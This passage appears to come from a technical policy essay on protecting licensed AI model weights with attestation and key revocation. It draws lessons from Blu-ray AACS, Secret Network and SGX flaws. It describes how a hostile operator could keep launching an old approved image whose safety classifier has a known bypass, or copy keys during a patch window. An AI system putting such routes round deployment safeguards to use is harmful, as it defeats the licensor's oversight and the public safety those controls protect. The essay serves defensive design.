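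Flaws in the licensor's own software raise the same problem. Suppose a licensor approves image 4 in January. In March, users discover that its classifier misses requests written in a certain code. The licensor builds image 5 and adds its measurement to the approved list, but leaves image 4's measurement on the list so that customers can upgrade when convenient.

A hostile operator saves a copy of image 4 and keeps launching it. The attestation report is genuine and fresh, and the measurement matches an approved value, so the key service releases the key. The operator can then use the published bypass as often as it likes without altering anything.

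Attestation identifies the old image correctly, so the licensor can close this gap by removing image 4 from the list. This must be done on every key service, including any on customers' premises. If every approval has an end date, as Meta adopted for WhatsApp, the approval expires even if somebody forgets to remove the image.

Checking the image and checking the firmware require separate rules. Image 5 can leak the key if it runs on a processor with a known flaw, and a fully patched processor will run image 4 exactly as the licensor wrote it, including the faulty classifier.

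### Keys that are already out

Withdrawing an approval blocks access only to future releases. With Blu-ray, for example, AACS-LA planned for leaks from the start by giving every player its own set of keys, so each new disc can exclude players whose keys have leaked.

Suppose there are eight players and player 3's keys leak. The maker of a new disc can encrypt the disc's key three times: once for players 1 and 2, once for player 4, and once for players 5 to 8. Player 3 can't decrypt any of these copies. The real scheme is a more compact version of this. But every disc pressed before the leak still has a copy of its key that player 3 can decrypt, and nobody can change the discs already sold.

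Van Schaik and colleagues found that AACS-LA does use this power. One series of updates excluded 45 players and a later one excluded a block of 1,000. According to the CCC conference talk *Full AACSess*, AACS-LA had also been quick to revoke keys under the original Blu-ray scheme, but people kept extracting new ones from software updates and games consoles.

A licensor can likewise refuse an operator the key to its next model, but a copied key still opens the current one.

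Secret Network had the same problem. It moved to a new shared secret, which protects later transactions, but users have to assume that earlier ones are exposed. Its machines had also saved the secret to disk, encrypted with a key from the processor, to avoid repeating attestation after every restart. SGX.Fail points out that anyone who had saved such a copy before October 2022 could extract the secret later. The approved software for a licensed model should therefore never write the key to disk, even encrypted, and should request it again at each launch.

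### A flaw from day 0 to day 120

Suppose researchers publish a flaw on day 0 that lets an administrator read protected memory. The manufacturer releases a patch on day 30, and the key service starts refusing unpatched machines on day 120. An honest customer installs the patch on day 40, while a hostile operator never installs it. Both of their servers have to renew the key every four hours, as described in the section on WhatsApp.

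The table compares this deadline with three earlier ones.

| Key service refuses unpatched machines from | Time the hostile operator has after disclosure | Honest customer's outage |
|---|---|---|
| Day 120 | 120 days | None |
| Day 45 | 45 days | None |
| Day 30 | 30 days | 10 days |
| Day 0 | Up to 4 hours | 40 days |

With the day 120 deadline, the patch exists for 90 days before anyone has to install it. Moving the deadline to day 45 does this customer no harm, so a licensor has little reason to accept a default as long as Intel's.

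Day 45 is still late, because the hostile operator needs to copy the key only once. If it does so on day 20, every later refusal is useless. For a model that would be dangerous without its classifier, the licensor should refuse unpatched machines from day 0 and let customers run a weaker model until they have the patch. The refusal takes effect quickly only because the servers have to keep renewing the key.

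The count also starts too late. Intel knew about ÆPIC Leak eight months before the public did, and someone else could have found it in that time. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail never get a patch, so an enforcement date won't help against them.

### How far the comparison holds

CyberLink had many customers it didn't know, and many of them lacked technical skills. The attestation scheme of the time even let a chip sign a report without revealing which chip it was. A model licensor, by contrast, might have twenty customers with three servers each. It can keep a list of all sixty machines, call each customer on day 0, and require by contract that patches be installed within a week. It can also inspect the servers and sue customers that break the contract.

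The researchers who developed WireTap, a physical attack described earlier, would favour such an arrangement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they recommended networks stop accepting strangers' machines as trusted without further permission.

Having few customers also weakens the licensor in one respect, because a hospital or ministry facing a 40-day outage can threaten to cancel a large contract, whereas a film fan who can't play a disc has no influence over the studio. The licensor should agree on the emergency rules with each customer before it delivers the weights, while neither side depends on them.

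Fewer customers mean fewer potential attackers, but not necessarily a small risk. If a million people own a Blu-ray player and one in 100,000 extracts its keys, there will be about ten leaks. If each of twenty licensees has a 1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. An organisation with its own engineers is also far more capable than most Blu-ray owners.

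A film never changes, but licensors replace their models often, so a stolen model soon loses much of its commercial value. Its danger doesn't fade in the same way, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, even if newer models are much more capable.

A studio loses some sales when a film leaks, but it can usually find the copies because people share them openly. A licensee that runs a model without its safeguards has good reason to keep quiet, so the licensor may never get the evidence it needs to sue. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's advice that weights that states might try to steal need a trusted execution environment (TEE) with protection against physical attack, whereas the rules for Blu-ray players accepted an ordinary PC in the customer's home.
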